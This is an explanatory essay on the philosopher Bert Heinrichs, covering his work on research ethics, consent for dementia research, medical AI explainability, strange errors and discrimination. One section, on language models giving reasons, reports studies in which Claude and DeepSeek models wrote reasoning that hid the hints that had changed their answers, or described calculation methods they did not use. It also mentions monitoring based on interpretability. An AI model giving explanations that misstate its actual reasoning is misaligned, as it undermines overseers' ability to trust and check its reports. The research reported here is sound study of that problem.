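# Bert Heinrichs: his career and his work on research ethics, neuroethics and the ethics of AI

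## Who is Bert Heinrichs, and what did he work on before AI?

Bert Heinrichs is a German philosopher and professor of ethics and applied ethics at the University of Bonn. Applied ethics addresses concrete moral questions, for example in medicine, research or technology. He also leads the research group "Neuroethics and Ethics of AI" at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large public research centre in western Germany. Neuroethics is the branch of applied ethics that covers brain research and technologies that read or change the brain. Before he turned to artificial intelligence (AI), Heinrichs worked for about fifteen years mainly on the ethics of research on human beings, especially on what people must know and agree to before a scientist may use them as test subjects.

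### Career and institutions

Heinrichs earned both his doctorate and his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at Bonn. His doctoral dissertation was published as *Forschung am Menschen* ("Research on Human Beings") in 2006. At the time he worked at the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE), also in Bonn. He completed his habilitation in 2012/2013 with a study of moral intuition, *Moralische Intuition und ethische Rechtfertigung* (2013).

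Heinrichs's chair belongs to the Institute for Science and Ethics (IWE). According to the institute's *About the IWE*, it grew out of a 1993 joint initiative of the universities of Bonn and Essen, Forschungszentrum Jülich and the German Aerospace Center, and has been a central research unit of the University of Bonn since 2010. Its director, Aimee van Wynsberghe, has given it a new focus on the environmental and social costs of AI. Heinrichs's own projects are mostly in medicine and brain research.

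The Jülich group is part of INM-7, the "Brain and Behaviour" section of the centre's Institute of Neuroscience and Medicine. Simon Eickhoff, a physician who also holds a professorship in Düsseldorf, directs INM-7. He studies the brain and its disorders using machine learning, in which a computer program finds patterns in many examples and applies them to new cases. According to Helmholtz's *Simon Eickhoff*, one aim is to find measurable signs of illness in brain scans and behavioural data so that doctors can detect diseases earlier. The philosophers in Heinrichs's group work in the same institute as people who build the kind of system whose ethics they study.

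Heinrichs's papers up to 2021 list a separate Jülich institute, INM-8, "Ethics in the Neurosciences". The DRZE's *Sandra Scholl, M.A.* page includes the CV of a former member, which lists her Jülich employer as INM-7 and adds "former: INM-8". This suggests that the ethicists moved into Eickhoff's institute.

According to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Neuroethics and Ethics in AI*, the group studies how to conduct brain research responsibly and how to bring new technologies into use within acceptable limits. It coordinates three externally funded projects. FRAIM seeks an ethical framework for AI in neuromedicine that goes beyond performance. DUMFE deals with dual use, where research results can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. AI-PHCA examines apps and other AI-based tools for the preventive health care of children and adolescents. Heinrichs's Institute for Science and Ethics profile,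 *Prof. Dr. Bert Heinrichs*, also lists NAWiStem3D, a project on neural organoids, which are three-dimensional brain models that researchers grow from stem cells to study conditions such as autism and Alzheimer's disease. He also manages RHUNE, a network for neuroethics in Germany.

Heinrichs has co-written much of his work on AI. With Eickhoff he has written about medical AI and about machine learning on brain data, with Charles Rathkopf, a philosopher at Jülich, about the errors that AI systems make, and with Aurélie Halsband about the use of AI to prevent suicide. In catalogues he is easy to confuse with Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs, who is also a philosopher at Jülich. Each published a book on moral knowledge in 2013 with the same publisher in Münster, and together with Markus Rüther they wrote an introduction to the ethics of AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022). Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs has worked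 separately on brain stimulation, the privacy of brain scans and the enhancement of mental capacities. Johannes Heinrichs, a philosopher of an older generation, was not involved in any of this work.

### When may researchers experiment on people?

A medical experiment exposes one person to risk largely for the benefit of others. In *Forschung am Menschen*, Heinrichs asks under what conditions that can be ethically defensible. He builds a general framework, then tests it on three disputed cases: research with minors, randomised clinical trials and research in developing countries.

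In each case, a different part of the usual justification is in doubt. Young children cannot give valid consent, but without studies on children, doctors have to guess at doses from results in adults. In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment a patient receives, so a doctor who enrols a patient can no longer choose the one that seems best for that patient. In a poor country, people may join a study because it is their only way to see a doctor, and they may later be unable to afford the finished drug. Andrea Arz de Falco reviewed the book in the *Zeitschrift für medizinische Ethik* in 2007 and praised it for joining existing debate and new ideas into a coherent whole that was also usable in practice. The publisher now advertises the book with that passage. Heinrichs returned to the first case in 2010, with a chapter on the ethics of research with minors in a volume he co-edited.

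Anyone who writes on these questions has to take a position on the four principles that the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made famous in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Respect for autonomy means letting people decide about their own lives, non-maleficence means not harming them, beneficence means helping them and preventing harm to them, and justice means distributing benefits and burdens fairly. These principles can conflict, as when a risky study promises great benefit to future patients, and the list does not settle which should prevail. Some critics therefore want a single supreme principle. In a 2010 article (abstract on PhilArchive), Heinrichs proposed a "third way" that commits the ethicist to neither approach.

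Heinrichs drew on Immanuel Kant more than once for questions of method. In a 2008 article, he criticises the habit of arguing from case examples without considering what they can prove, and takes his main guidance from Kant's own sparing use of them. In a 2012 article, he traces the division of ethics into basic and applied parts back to the structure of Kant's moral philosophy. He also rejects the common account that applied ethics arose in the United States in the 1960s as an unforeseen reaction to new social problems.

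In "Delimiting the concept of research" (2007), Heinrichs and the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti tried to define research. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a definition matters because societies want to promote research for its benefits to people, and also to regulate it. Bortolotti and Heinrichs argue that whether an activity counts as research depends on both its procedure and its function. For example, a surgeon who tries an unusual technique on one patient because everything else has failed departs from routine, but does so to help that patient. A team that tries the same technique on two hundred patients under a fixed protocol aims to gain general knowledge, though the operation itself may look identical. A definition based only on procedure could miss this difference in purpose, while one based only on purpose would count any curious tinkering as science.

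In most countries, a committee must review a study on human beings before it begins. In German, such a body is called an *Ethikkommission* ("ethics committee"), a name Heinrichs thinks invites misunderstandings. He proposed *Patientenschutzkommission* ("patient protection committee") instead. In his view, the committee's main task is to protect participants by checking how researchers inform them and obtain their consent, estimating the risks and burdens, and ensuring that recruitment and selection are fair. The new name makes this task clear, but many research participants are healthy volunteers, not patients.

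Heinrichs moved into neuroethics as brain scanning gave these older questions a new form. A volunteer's scan for a memory study, for example, may happen to show what could be a tumour. Specialists call this an incidental finding. In a 2011 article, Heinrichs argued that the existing frameworks of research ethics are not specific enough to deal with such findings. He asked in particular how researchers can guarantee a participant's right not to know, and whether a neuroradiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading brain scans, should have to check every research scan. A compulsory check would catch more treatable disease, but it would also reveal things that some participants would rather not know.

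Heinrichs was also one of the twenty-two signatories of the Bonn PRINTEGER Statement, which Forsberg, Anthun and colleagues (2018) published as *Working with Research Integrity*. PRINTEGER was a European project on honesty and misconduct in science. Its panel exchanged recommendations in two rounds of email and settled the text at a one-day meeting in Bonn on 7 February 2018. The signatories mainly argue that "researchers' morals alone cannot ensure research integrity", so universities and research institutes have to create the conditions for it. They say institutions should train staff at every career level, protect whistle-blowers and treat accused researchers as innocent until proven guilty. Institutions should also avoid strong incentives based on a single number, such as bonuses for publication counts, because these can tempt people into manipulation. Each should have an ombudsperson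 whom researchers can consult in confidence without opening a formal case. The signatories acted in a private capacity and agreed on the whole text, so no single recommendation can be attributed to Heinrichs alone.

### Consent before dementia

His argument about dementia research is the most detailed example of how he works. Researchers who want to understand or treat late dementia need to study people who have it, and those people can no longer consent. One proposed solution is an advance research directive, a document in which someone who can still decide records a wish to take part in research later, much as a living will records wishes about treatment. Switzerland provided for such advance consent in a 2011 law, and Germany added a similar provision when it adapted its medicines law to a European regulation.

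In *Advance research directives*, Heinrichs (2021) gives three reasons in favour of such directives. They let people carry their values, such as a wish to help future patients, into a time when they can no longer express them. They spare relatives from having to guess what the patient would have wanted, which relatives often get wrong. They also make possible important research that would otherwise be ethically very doubtful.

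The difficulty is how much the person knows when signing. Heinrichs adopts a distinction from Matthé Scholten and colleagues between *token disclosure*, which informs a participant about one specific trial, and *type disclosure*, which covers only the general aims, methods, risks and burdens of a kind of study. Suppose a woman of seventy learns she has early Alzheimer's disease and signs a directive in favour of brain scans and blood tests. Nine years later, a team wants to enrol her in a trial of a new scanning method. Nobody could have described the trial to her when she signed because it had not yet been designed, and she can no longer understand the details.

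If the law requires token disclosure, directives for dementia research become useless. If it accepts type disclosure, researchers can tell a vulnerable group less than they must tell healthy adults. The *Declaration of Helsinki*, the World Medical Association's code for research on human beings, obliges researchers to tell competent participants about aims, methods, funding, conflicts of interest, expected benefits, risks and more. Defenders of directives usually try to explain why weaker consent is enough for dementia patients. Heinrichs thinks this concedes too much, since it introduces a double standard that they then have to excuse.

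He attacks an earlier step, the assumption that consent becomes better the more the person understands. He replaces it with a theory he had developed in a 2019 article. On this theory, consent is a *declarative speech act*, an utterance that changes the moral or legal situation by being made, as when an employee says "I resign". Before a participant consents to something a researcher wants to do, the researcher has no right to do it. Afterwards the researcher may do it, and a third person no longer has a duty or a right to stop the researcher.

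Such an act succeeds only under certain conditions, two of which matter here. The first concerns the relationship between A and B. The second is that both must share an understanding of the *impact* of φ on A, though not necessarily of φ itself. The woman in the example has to know that she will lie still in a narrow tube, that this may frighten her, and that she will probably gain nothing from it, but she doesn't have to understand how the new scanner works.

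Heinrichs concludes from this that there is no fixed list of items that every participant must hear. How much information is adequate depends on the study, its risks and the relationship between the people involved. He argues that without a general standard, there can be no double standard. This inference is a little quick, because it answers the charge that directives break a universal rule but doesn't show that type disclosure is adequate in this context. The condition about impact makes that harder to show, because the burdens of a trial often depend on details that nobody knows in advance. A directive for "brain scans", for example, covers both a ten-minute session and a series of long ones with injections.

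Heinrichs proposes a procedure to address this. Family doctors would raise the subject of research during ordinary check-ups from a certain age on, and return to it over the years. If a patient showed interest, the doctor would use current studies as examples and record the patient's reactions. By the time the patient signed, the file would show in fair detail what he or she was willing to undergo. Heinrichs considers such a record better evidence of a person's will than a signature alone.

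His own theory creates a problem for the proposal. Consent always goes from one party to another, and the family doctor will not carry out the research. If the doctor merely passes on the patient's wishes, the directive becomes evidence for a proxy's decision rather than the patient's own consent. Heinrichs therefore wants a representative of a research institution, or a contact arranged by a patient organisation, to talk to the future participant and agree on the directive with them, while the doctor acts as a facilitator. People care whom they are helping, and someone may trust one institute and dislike another.

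This only partly repairs the argument. In the example, the team that arrives after nine years may consist of people who were still at school when the woman signed. Heinrichs considers it enough that the participant has "some idea who will be involved" and accepts it. That is reasonable as policy, but the participant is then consenting to an institution, which is a looser relationship than the one between A and B that the theory began with.

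He is also cautious about how widely the permission should apply. The narrowest version would allow type disclosure only for studies that may benefit the participant and carry minimal risk. The widest would also allow it for studies with no such benefit and more than minimal risk. The *Declaration of Helsinki* allows non-therapeutic research on people who cannot consent only under strict conditions, including minimal risk and minimal burden. Heinrichs says it would be reasonable to keep these protections, but he also notes that a general limit fits badly with a case-by-case approach, and he leaves the matter open.

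Heinrichs responds to several objections. One is that recruiters might abuse the scheme to lower standards. He replies that it demands more of them, since they need a long, documented relationship with a person before enrolling them. Another is that a patient might change after signing a directive. Heinrichs imagines someone with late-stage Alzheimer's disease who signed one years ago, now takes part in a study that fits it, and shows severe discomfort. He argues that researchers should treat this as dissent despite the directive, and in most cases take the person out of the study. An independent trustee could also watch over participants.

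Another worry is that healthy participants might lose their claim to full information if no standard list exists. Heinrichs answers that anyone who wants all the details may have them, but participants may also decline them and settle for type disclosure. He acknowledges that letting participants decline conflicts with the *Declaration of Helsinki*, which does not allow competent participants to waive this information.

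The practical objection is harder to dismiss. Family doctors would need to hold repeated conversations and research institutions would need to make a lasting commitment, yet the studies Heinrichs reviews give little sign of strong demand. When the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health gave all its adult inpatients information about directives over six months in 2000, 11 per cent completed one. In a Canadian survey, 80.9 per cent of respondents had voiced preferences about their future health care, but only 19.5 per cent had done so about research. In another study, 82.9 per cent of dementia patients were willing to leave later decisions about research to their relatives, the arrangement that directives are meant to improve on. Heinrichs hopes that closer contact with researchers would make people more willing, but grants that the findings on this are unclear.

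Jongsma and van de Vathorst reach a similar conclusion without a new theory of consent. In *Beyond competence* (2015), they stress that people with dementia were once able to decide, and argue that using their earlier decisions is compatible with protecting them. Heinrichs adds an account of consent that is supposed to hold for everyone, with or without dementia. He has since applied the idea well outside medicine. In "Between consenting avatars" (2026), he and Clemens Uhing use consent to test when conduct in virtual worlds is wrong, according to the Institute for Science and Ethics.

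### Persons as the foundation

These arguments rest on a position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and how anyone can justify them. In his 2013 book, *Moralische Intuition und ethische Rechtfertigung*, Heinrichs defends a form of ethical intuitionism, the view that reason can grasp some moral truths directly, without deriving them from others. He accepts only one such truth, that persons are ends in themselves, and holds that all concrete norms are constructed on that basis and open to reasoned criticism. A 2018 article presents the same combination as an "unorthodox hybrid theory". His later work on AI relies on both elements, persons and the reasons they give each other. In a review of the book, Eck (2016) grants that its approach reduces dogmatism to a minimum, but objects that if the single foundation fails, every norm built on it could be correct only by accident.

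## Who is responsible when a medical AI that no one can explain is wrong?

Heinrichs holds that the doctor who makes the diagnosis stays responsible, and that she can bear this responsibility only if she can judge how reliable the computer's result is. In *Your evidence?* (2020), Heinrichs and Eickhoff concluded that regulators should require some degree of explainability before approving a medical AI system. Heinrichs has since softened this demand and looked for other safeguards.

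The article appeared online in 2019 and in print in *Human Brain Mapping* in 2020. Its title comes from a Harry Potter film in which Harry accuses a schoolmate, Professor Snape asks for his evidence, and Harry replies that he just knows. A patient would hardly accept that reply from a doctor, but a doctor who sees only the output of an AI system can offer little more.

### What it means to explain a diagnosis

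Many machine-learning systems are *epistemically opaque*, meaning that their users do not or cannot know the relevant steps inside them. Heinrichs and Eickhoff distinguish two ways of reducing this opacity. *Results interpretability* means being able to say which aspects of the data led to a particular output. Doctors do something similar when they tell a patient that her heart is slightly enlarged for her age, but that this is common in women with her medical history and needs only a check in six months. *Model interpretability* means being able to understand which features a model uses and how it weighs and combines them. Doctors need this background knowledge to judge whether a result is plausible and how it fits with what else they know about the patient.

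Heinrichs and Eickhoff assume that more interpretable models are usually less accurate. Linear models are the easiest to interpret, because they multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, is almost as clear unless it is deep. A nearest-neighbour method gives a new patient the diagnosis most common among the most similar earlier patients, but people find it hard to picture similarity across thousands of measurements. Ensembles combine many simple models fitted to different parts of the data. Deep neural networks, which pass the data through many layers and often contain millions of adjustable numbers, are the most accurate in many fields and the hardest to understand.

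This ranking holds only when there is enough training data. Brain-imaging studies often include few patients, and simple models can then do very well. Heinrichs and Eickhoff report that, except for Alzheimer's disease, systems that tell patients from healthy people are rarely more than 80 to 85 per cent accurate, and that accuracy tends to fall as studies get larger, which suggests that the early results were too optimistic. They also warn against describing performance as "super-human", because developers score these systems against doctors' diagnoses. Some of those diagnoses are disputable, so a system that recognised the real disease could score worse than one that copied the doctors.

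The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that making a model more accurate generally makes it harder to interpret. In a 2019 article, she argued that simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or blood values. She wants high-stakes decisions to rely on models that people can understand from the start, not on opaque models that are explained afterwards. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) takes a middle position, holding that the size of the trade-off depends on the field, the resources available and the risks.

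Deep networks have a clearer advantage with raw images. In 2017, for example, one network matched dermatologists on photographs of skin lesions. For small brain-imaging studies, the caveat about sample size already supports much of Rudin's point. If she is right, the case for requiring explainability is stronger, because regulators could require it without much loss of accuracy.

### When the score contradicts the other findings

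People ask for evidence partly to find out whether a claim is true. Heinrichs and Eickhoff argue that people also want to understand the claim, even when they already trust the speaker. The two adopt the philosopher Christoph Kelp's account of understanding as "well-connected knowledge". On this account, a person understands something by knowing facts about it and how those facts are related, for example which causes or implies another, so understanding comes in degrees.

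Their main example is a system that indicates a high risk of Parkinson's disease. The doctor also has brain scans, laboratory results and the patient's history, and she can see how these are related. For instance, the history may lead her to expect what the scans show. She cannot relate the risk score to the other findings in this way, so she knows one more fact without understanding the patient's condition any better.

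The problem becomes serious if the scans, laboratory results and history do not support the score. The doctor must then ask whether the findings really conflict, whether another reading would reconcile them and, if not, which to dismiss. Heinrichs and Eickhoff think she cannot fully answer these questions without knowing what the score is based on. In their view, methods that highlight the most important parts of the data do not solve this, because they usually do not show how those parts combined to produce the result.

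They grant that a system's past reliability gives the doctor some evidence, but they underrate how much. Suppose her own examination leaves a 5 per cent chance that a patient will develop Parkinson's, and the system flags 90 per cent of people who will develop the disease and 10 per cent of those who will not. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, a positive result raises the odds from 1:19 to 9:19, or from 5 per cent to about 32 per cent. The doctor has then weighed the result against her own contrary evidence without knowing how the system reached it.

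However, the calculation assumes that the system's errors are unrelated to the evidence she has already considered. If the system used the same brain scans, she may be counting part of the evidence twice, and she cannot tell how much without knowing which features it used. Tests on many patients with the same combination of findings could replace that knowledge, but such tests rarely exist for unusual combinations, which is where interpretability is most valuable.

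### Why opacity makes blame difficult

When a treatment goes wrong, other experts can review the evidence the doctor relied on. They will call her grossly negligent if she missed something obvious, but will probably excuse her if no expert would have noticed the problem. Heinrichs and Eickhoff argue that experts cannot review an opaque system's diagnosis in this way, because nobody can retrace how the system reached it. The programmers are not necessarily at fault either, since they set the training goals but did not choose what the system learned.

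The argument rests on an idea from two American philosophers. Wilfrid Sellars used the term *space of reasons* for the practice in which people make claims, justify them and hold one another to them. Robert Brandom developed this into a theory of assertion, in which someone who makes a claim allows others to rely on it and takes on a duty to defend it. If a doctor says "You have Parkinson's disease", the patient may plan his life accordingly, and the doctor owes him an answer if he asks how she knows.

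The output of an AI system looks like a claim that someone has a duty to defend, and people draw conclusions from it as they would from such a claim. But the system cannot take on that duty, and Heinrichs and Eickhoff think it is too opaque for the doctor or the programmer to do so either. They call such output an *inferential vagrant* because people use it as a reason although no one can take responsibility for it.

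This goes a little too far, because a doctor can still answer for her decision to rely on the system. Reviewers can ask whether anyone had tested it on similar patients, whether she knew its error rate and whether she ignored signs that it was wrong, although its opacity prevents them from checking whether its own reasoning was sound.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, where a machine causes harm but no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Sven Nyholm replied in 2018 that such machines act in collaboration with people, which leaves little room for a gap. Heinrichs and Eickhoff, who do not try to refute either philosopher, agree that the usual way of assigning responsibility fails for opaque systems. They infer that AI will not replace doctors, even in the distant future, but will have a role like that of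 laboratory tests, whose results a doctor weighs before making the final judgement. Their argument shows at most that AI *should* not replace doctors, because hospitals could still adopt systems even if nobody can be held responsible for them.

For brain medicine, they suggest a printed sheet, similar to a laboratory report, that lists the probabilities of Parkinson's, depression, Alzheimer's and other disorders, and the system's accuracy in well-conducted tests. The doctor, more than the patient, would then need to understand the system. They also call for research into how much opacity patients and medical staff accept. Doctors appear divided. *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI* reports a survey of 600 physicians in which 44.2 per cent agreed that confusion over an AI system's logic creates stress for doctors, while most of the others disagreed.

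The ethicist Alex John London objected in 2019 that medicine does not meet such a standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Trials showed that these drugs work, and London thinks rigorous testing can justify the use of AI in the same way.

In a similar case that Heinrichs and Eickhoff discuss, most patients do not care how a blood test works but would be disturbed to learn that their doctor did not know either. This does not answer London, because doctors prescribe lithium without knowing how it works. A better reply is that a drug is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a diagnostic system may depend on some detail of the scanners that produced its training data and fail elsewhere without warning. A successful trial of such a system is therefore weaker evidence about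 the next patient than a successful drug trial.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, also argues that explanations are needed and that validation alone is not enough. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* lists other reasons from the literature that concern the people affected by a decision, including their ability to stand up for themselves and to share in decisions about their treatment. Still, London's examples show that requiring explanations in every case would be hard to justify, since it would exclude well-tested systems that save lives.

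### Has Heinrichs given up the demand for explanation?

Heinrichs's demand has clearly weakened since 2020, though not at once. In a 2021 article, he and a co-author asked whether AI systems make claims at all or, as they put it, whether aliens have entered the space of reasons. An online shop that recommends a novel seems to claim that the customer will like it, and customers treat this as a reason to buy. But the shop's software cannot discuss or defend its recommendation as a bookseller can. They conclude that present systems are sophisticated tools, and that a doctor who uses AI makes the claim herself, just as someone reading a temperature from a thermometer does. They add that if a tool is so opaque that its users must rely on it blindly, it may be better not to treat its output as evidence at all.

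A year later, Heinrichs took a more permissive view in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability* (Patil and Heinrichs, 2022), written with Kaustubh Patil, a machine-learning researcher at Jülich. They still consider the demand for explanation "generally correct", but warn that making it a requirement could slow the development of AI. They expect the most powerful systems to become too complex for anyone to understand. They also point out that human experts are poor at explaining themselves. The "expert systems" of the 1980s, which were supposed to follow rules supplied by specialists, failed partly because the specialists could not put their knowledge into words.

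Patil and Heinrichs propose *verifiability* as an additional safeguard. A system that predicts Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan would also predict facts the doctor can check, such as the patient's age and sex. If it predicted that a 70-year-old woman was a 40-year-old man, the doctor would know something had gone wrong.

The check works only if the system tends to get age and Alzheimer's wrong together, for example because the scan is blurred. If the errors were fully independent, a correct guess about age would not help the doctor judge the Alzheimer's prediction. Patil and Heinrichs's statistical argument is therefore flawed, because it relies on the predictions being somewhat independent and so unlikely all to be wrong together. Their design does encourage shared errors, since all the predictions draw on one internal summary of the data. They admit that nobody yet knows which checks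 suit which diseases, and that a poor choice would make the method a gimmick. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that explanations improve decisions only if they help people check whether the AI's answer is correct.

### Strange errors

The 2020 article cited the EU expert group's guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in support of explainability. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, reject trustworthiness as the central concept. If trusting someone means presuming that they care about others, the concept does not fit machines, which have no such motives. The philosopher Thi Nguyen instead describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, like that of a climber who stops thinking about the rope. People can have this attitude toward objects, but it would be dangerous for those who decide how to use or regulate AI. Rathkopf and Heinrichs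 think, however, that the public could reasonably trust a good system of regulation.

A third possibility is that "trustworthy" means reliable. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that the kind of error matters as well as the number. In their example, an oncologist judges 950 of 1,000 cases correctly and an AI system gets 990 right, so it seems obvious that one should believe the system when the two disagree about chemotherapy. To show why the kind of error also matters, they draw on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who imagined a man called Roger who almost always recognises pictures of cubes but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. Such a mistake would make people doubt whether his other answers were well founded.

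Rathkopf and Heinrichs call mistakes of this kind *strange errors* and define them by two conditions. They result from changes in the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and they would seem radically wrong to anyone who knew the right answer. In a well-known experiment, researchers very slightly altered a photograph of a panda, and a neural network then labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Strange errors can also happen by accident. They are more likely when a system chooses among hundreds of diagnoses than when it only checks for one disease.

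The paper's medical example, in which a system diagnoses a brain tumour as meningitis, is less convincing, since doctors can also confuse tumours with inflammation on a scan. The broader idea does not depend on this example. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) similarly argue that AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar ways.

Developers may not be to blame for strange errors, because people are usually culpable only for harm that they foresaw or should have foreseen, and no amount of care would have enabled the developers to predict a particular strange error. Humphreys suggested excluding systems whose errors are too strange. Under this rule, no input may produce an output farther than a fixed distance from an accurate description. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that nobody can test every possible input, and that the rule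 might exclude systems that are more accurate overall than their replacements.

They conclude that victims should be able to receive compensation even if no guilty person can be found. They also say that harm can occur for which no one is to blame, yet later call it unlikely that cases will arise in which no one is at all culpable. Both statements can be true if nobody is to blame for the particular error, but developers, hospitals and doctors are culpable when they know that such errors occur and fail to take precautions or warn patients. This is more workable than the 2020 position because it gives each of them a duty that does not depend on understanding the system.

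In *Prediction and explainability in AI*, Raz, Heinrichs and colleagues (2024) observe that there is no longer agreement on the right default balance between accuracy and explanation, and that the competing positions partly reflect professions' claims to authority. In "From digital bench to bedside", Heinrichs and Julian Caspers warn against exaggerated fears and excessive hopes. According to a summary by the Institute for Science and Ethics, the real challenges they discuss include clinical testing, the interaction between people and AI, discrimination, education, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The summary does not list explainability.

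### When a language model gives reasons

In 2020, Heinrichs and Eickhoff wrote that no model could give reasons for an individual diagnosis in plain language, and that this would probably be true for quite some time. A doctor can now ask a language model to explain its tentative diagnosis of Parkinson's and get a fluent paragraph about the patient's tremor, gait and scans.

A model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic put hints in test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reported that in these cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One process estimated the sum while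 another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

Explainability also has theoretical limits. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites proofs that computing explanations that are both readable and faithful is intractable for most non-trivial models. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of the company's models, shifted its focus away from explaining them completely. Jack Lindsey's "Interpretability team priorities update" reports that explaining models fully has proven difficult, while translating their internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

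Language models also reopen the question of whether AI can make claims. In his 2025 chapter "Varieties of Decision-Making", Heinrichs classifies agents by whether they can report on their decisions and by how transparent those decisions are to the agents themselves or to observers. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he considers the difference between discursive and non-discursive agents the most profound. In the terms of his earlier work, a discursive agent can give and ask for reasons. Marchettoni's *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (2025) argues that an AI system belongs in the space of reasons if it can take part in this exchange, however complex its inner workings are. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a language model's sentences have no meaning, because meaning depends on a speaker's intentions. Heinrichs's test is whether a system can commit itself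 to what it says, and fluent text alone does not show that it can.

An explanation can help a doctor answer for a diagnosis even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it. On Brandom's account, giving a reason means taking on a duty to defend it, which is different from reporting what happened in one's head. If a model points to an abnormality on a scan, the doctor can look at the scan and decide whether it supports the diagnosis. If it does, she can adopt the reason as her own and defend it. But a plausible reason may also keep her from noticing that the model relied on something irrelevant, which would make a strange error harder to catch.

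### The legal right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentions a right to an explanation of automated decisions in recital 71, part of its introductory text. Legal scholars disagreed about whether this created an enforceable right. Heinrichs and Eickhoff left the dispute open and took the passage as a sign that explanations matter to many people.

The EU Court of Justice settled much of the dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company may, for example, explain how different data would have changed the result, but handing over a formula is not enough. If the company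 claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show it to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date this right would start to apply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, but that proposal concerned a different chapter of the Act.

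Neither right fits the Parkinson's case well. The GDPR right concerns decisions that are essentially automated, so it may not apply if a doctor weighs the score against other findings. Article 86 covers a list of uses that includes emergency triage and access to public health care. It does not cover software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, which is usually the case for diagnostic software. The patient would then have to rely on the doctor's ordinary duty to inform him before treatment, which she can fulfil only as far as she understands the score.

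## Does AI make discrimination worse?

In "Discrimination in the age of artificial intelligence", which appeared online in 2021, Heinrichs argues that AI can make discrimination worse in one particular way, when an opaque system hides a breach of rules that people already accept. He rejects the general claim that AI makes discrimination worse. Other writers had gone further, such as the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who wrote in *Automating Inequality* that automated decisions intensify discrimination and criminalise the poor. Heinrichs objects that critics often use the word "discrimination" as if it proved that something was wrong, so he begins with what the word means.

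### What counts as discrimination

Heinrichs starts from a definition that the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2006, on which discriminating against people means treating them worse than others because they belong, or seem to belong, to a different *socially salient* group. A group is socially salient if membership affects how people deal with one another in many areas of life, as race, sex and religion do. Hiring only people with green eyes might be wrong, but it would not be discrimination, because eye color does not define a socially salient group. For the same reason, rejecting unqualified applicants would not be discrimination.

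The philosopher Frej Thomsen objected in 2013 that no test picks out the right groups. If the test is that people cannot change the trait, it includes shoe size but leaves out religion. If the test is the group's place in a particular society, the definition excludes an employer with a private preference for green eyes, and Thomsen considers that exclusion arbitrary.

Heinrichs adds an example from his 2007 article, "What is discrimination and when is it morally wrong?". A bikini manufacturer rejects all the men who apply to be models. Sex is a socially salient trait, yet hardly anyone would call this discrimination. In 2007 Heinrichs wrote of a "factual link" between the job and the trait, but in 2021 he argues that such links are never purely factual. An employer who would have to rebuild an office for a wheelchair user can also cite a fact, the cost, and most people think the employer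 should often pay it.

He therefore revises the definition. In his version, X discriminates against Y if four things are true:

- X treats Y differently from someone else.
- The treatment is worse for Y, or X believes it is.
- X does this because the two people belong to different groups, or because X thinks they do.
- The treatment violates an *established weighting* of the ethical concerns that matter in that context, which Heinrichs calls ω.

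He has dropped the requirement that the group be socially salient and added the condition about ω. The concerns in ω include respect for people's self-determination, avoiding harm, justice and the memory of past unfairness. In hiring, for instance, an employer's freedom to choose anyone conflicts with an applicant's claim to be judged on qualifications, and most societies have decided that the applicant's claim usually prevails.

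For Heinrichs, an act counts as discrimination only because it violates ω, whereas people tend to say that an act is wrong because it is discrimination. Calling an act discrimination therefore states the conclusion of a moral argument and cannot serve as a premise in it. Nor can anyone weigh discrimination against other concerns, because reaching that conclusion already involved weighing them.

Lippert-Rasmussen's definition is morally neutral. He thinks discrimination is bad only when it harms people, and that the harm is what makes it bad. The American legal philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that it is wrong when it demeans people, whether or not it harms them. In *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, Reinhardt (2024) retells Hellman's main example, from Nelson Mandela's autobiography. South African prisons under apartheid made Black prisoners wear shorts and gave the others long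 trousers. Shorts suited the climate, but the rule treated grown men as boys.

Heinrichs thinks no single feature makes all discrimination wrong. The wrong may lie in harm in one case, disrespect in another and a lost opportunity in a third, depending on which concern was given the most weight. This is plausible, but it makes his definition less useful in new cases, where Lippert-Rasmussen would at least look for harm and Hellman for contempt.

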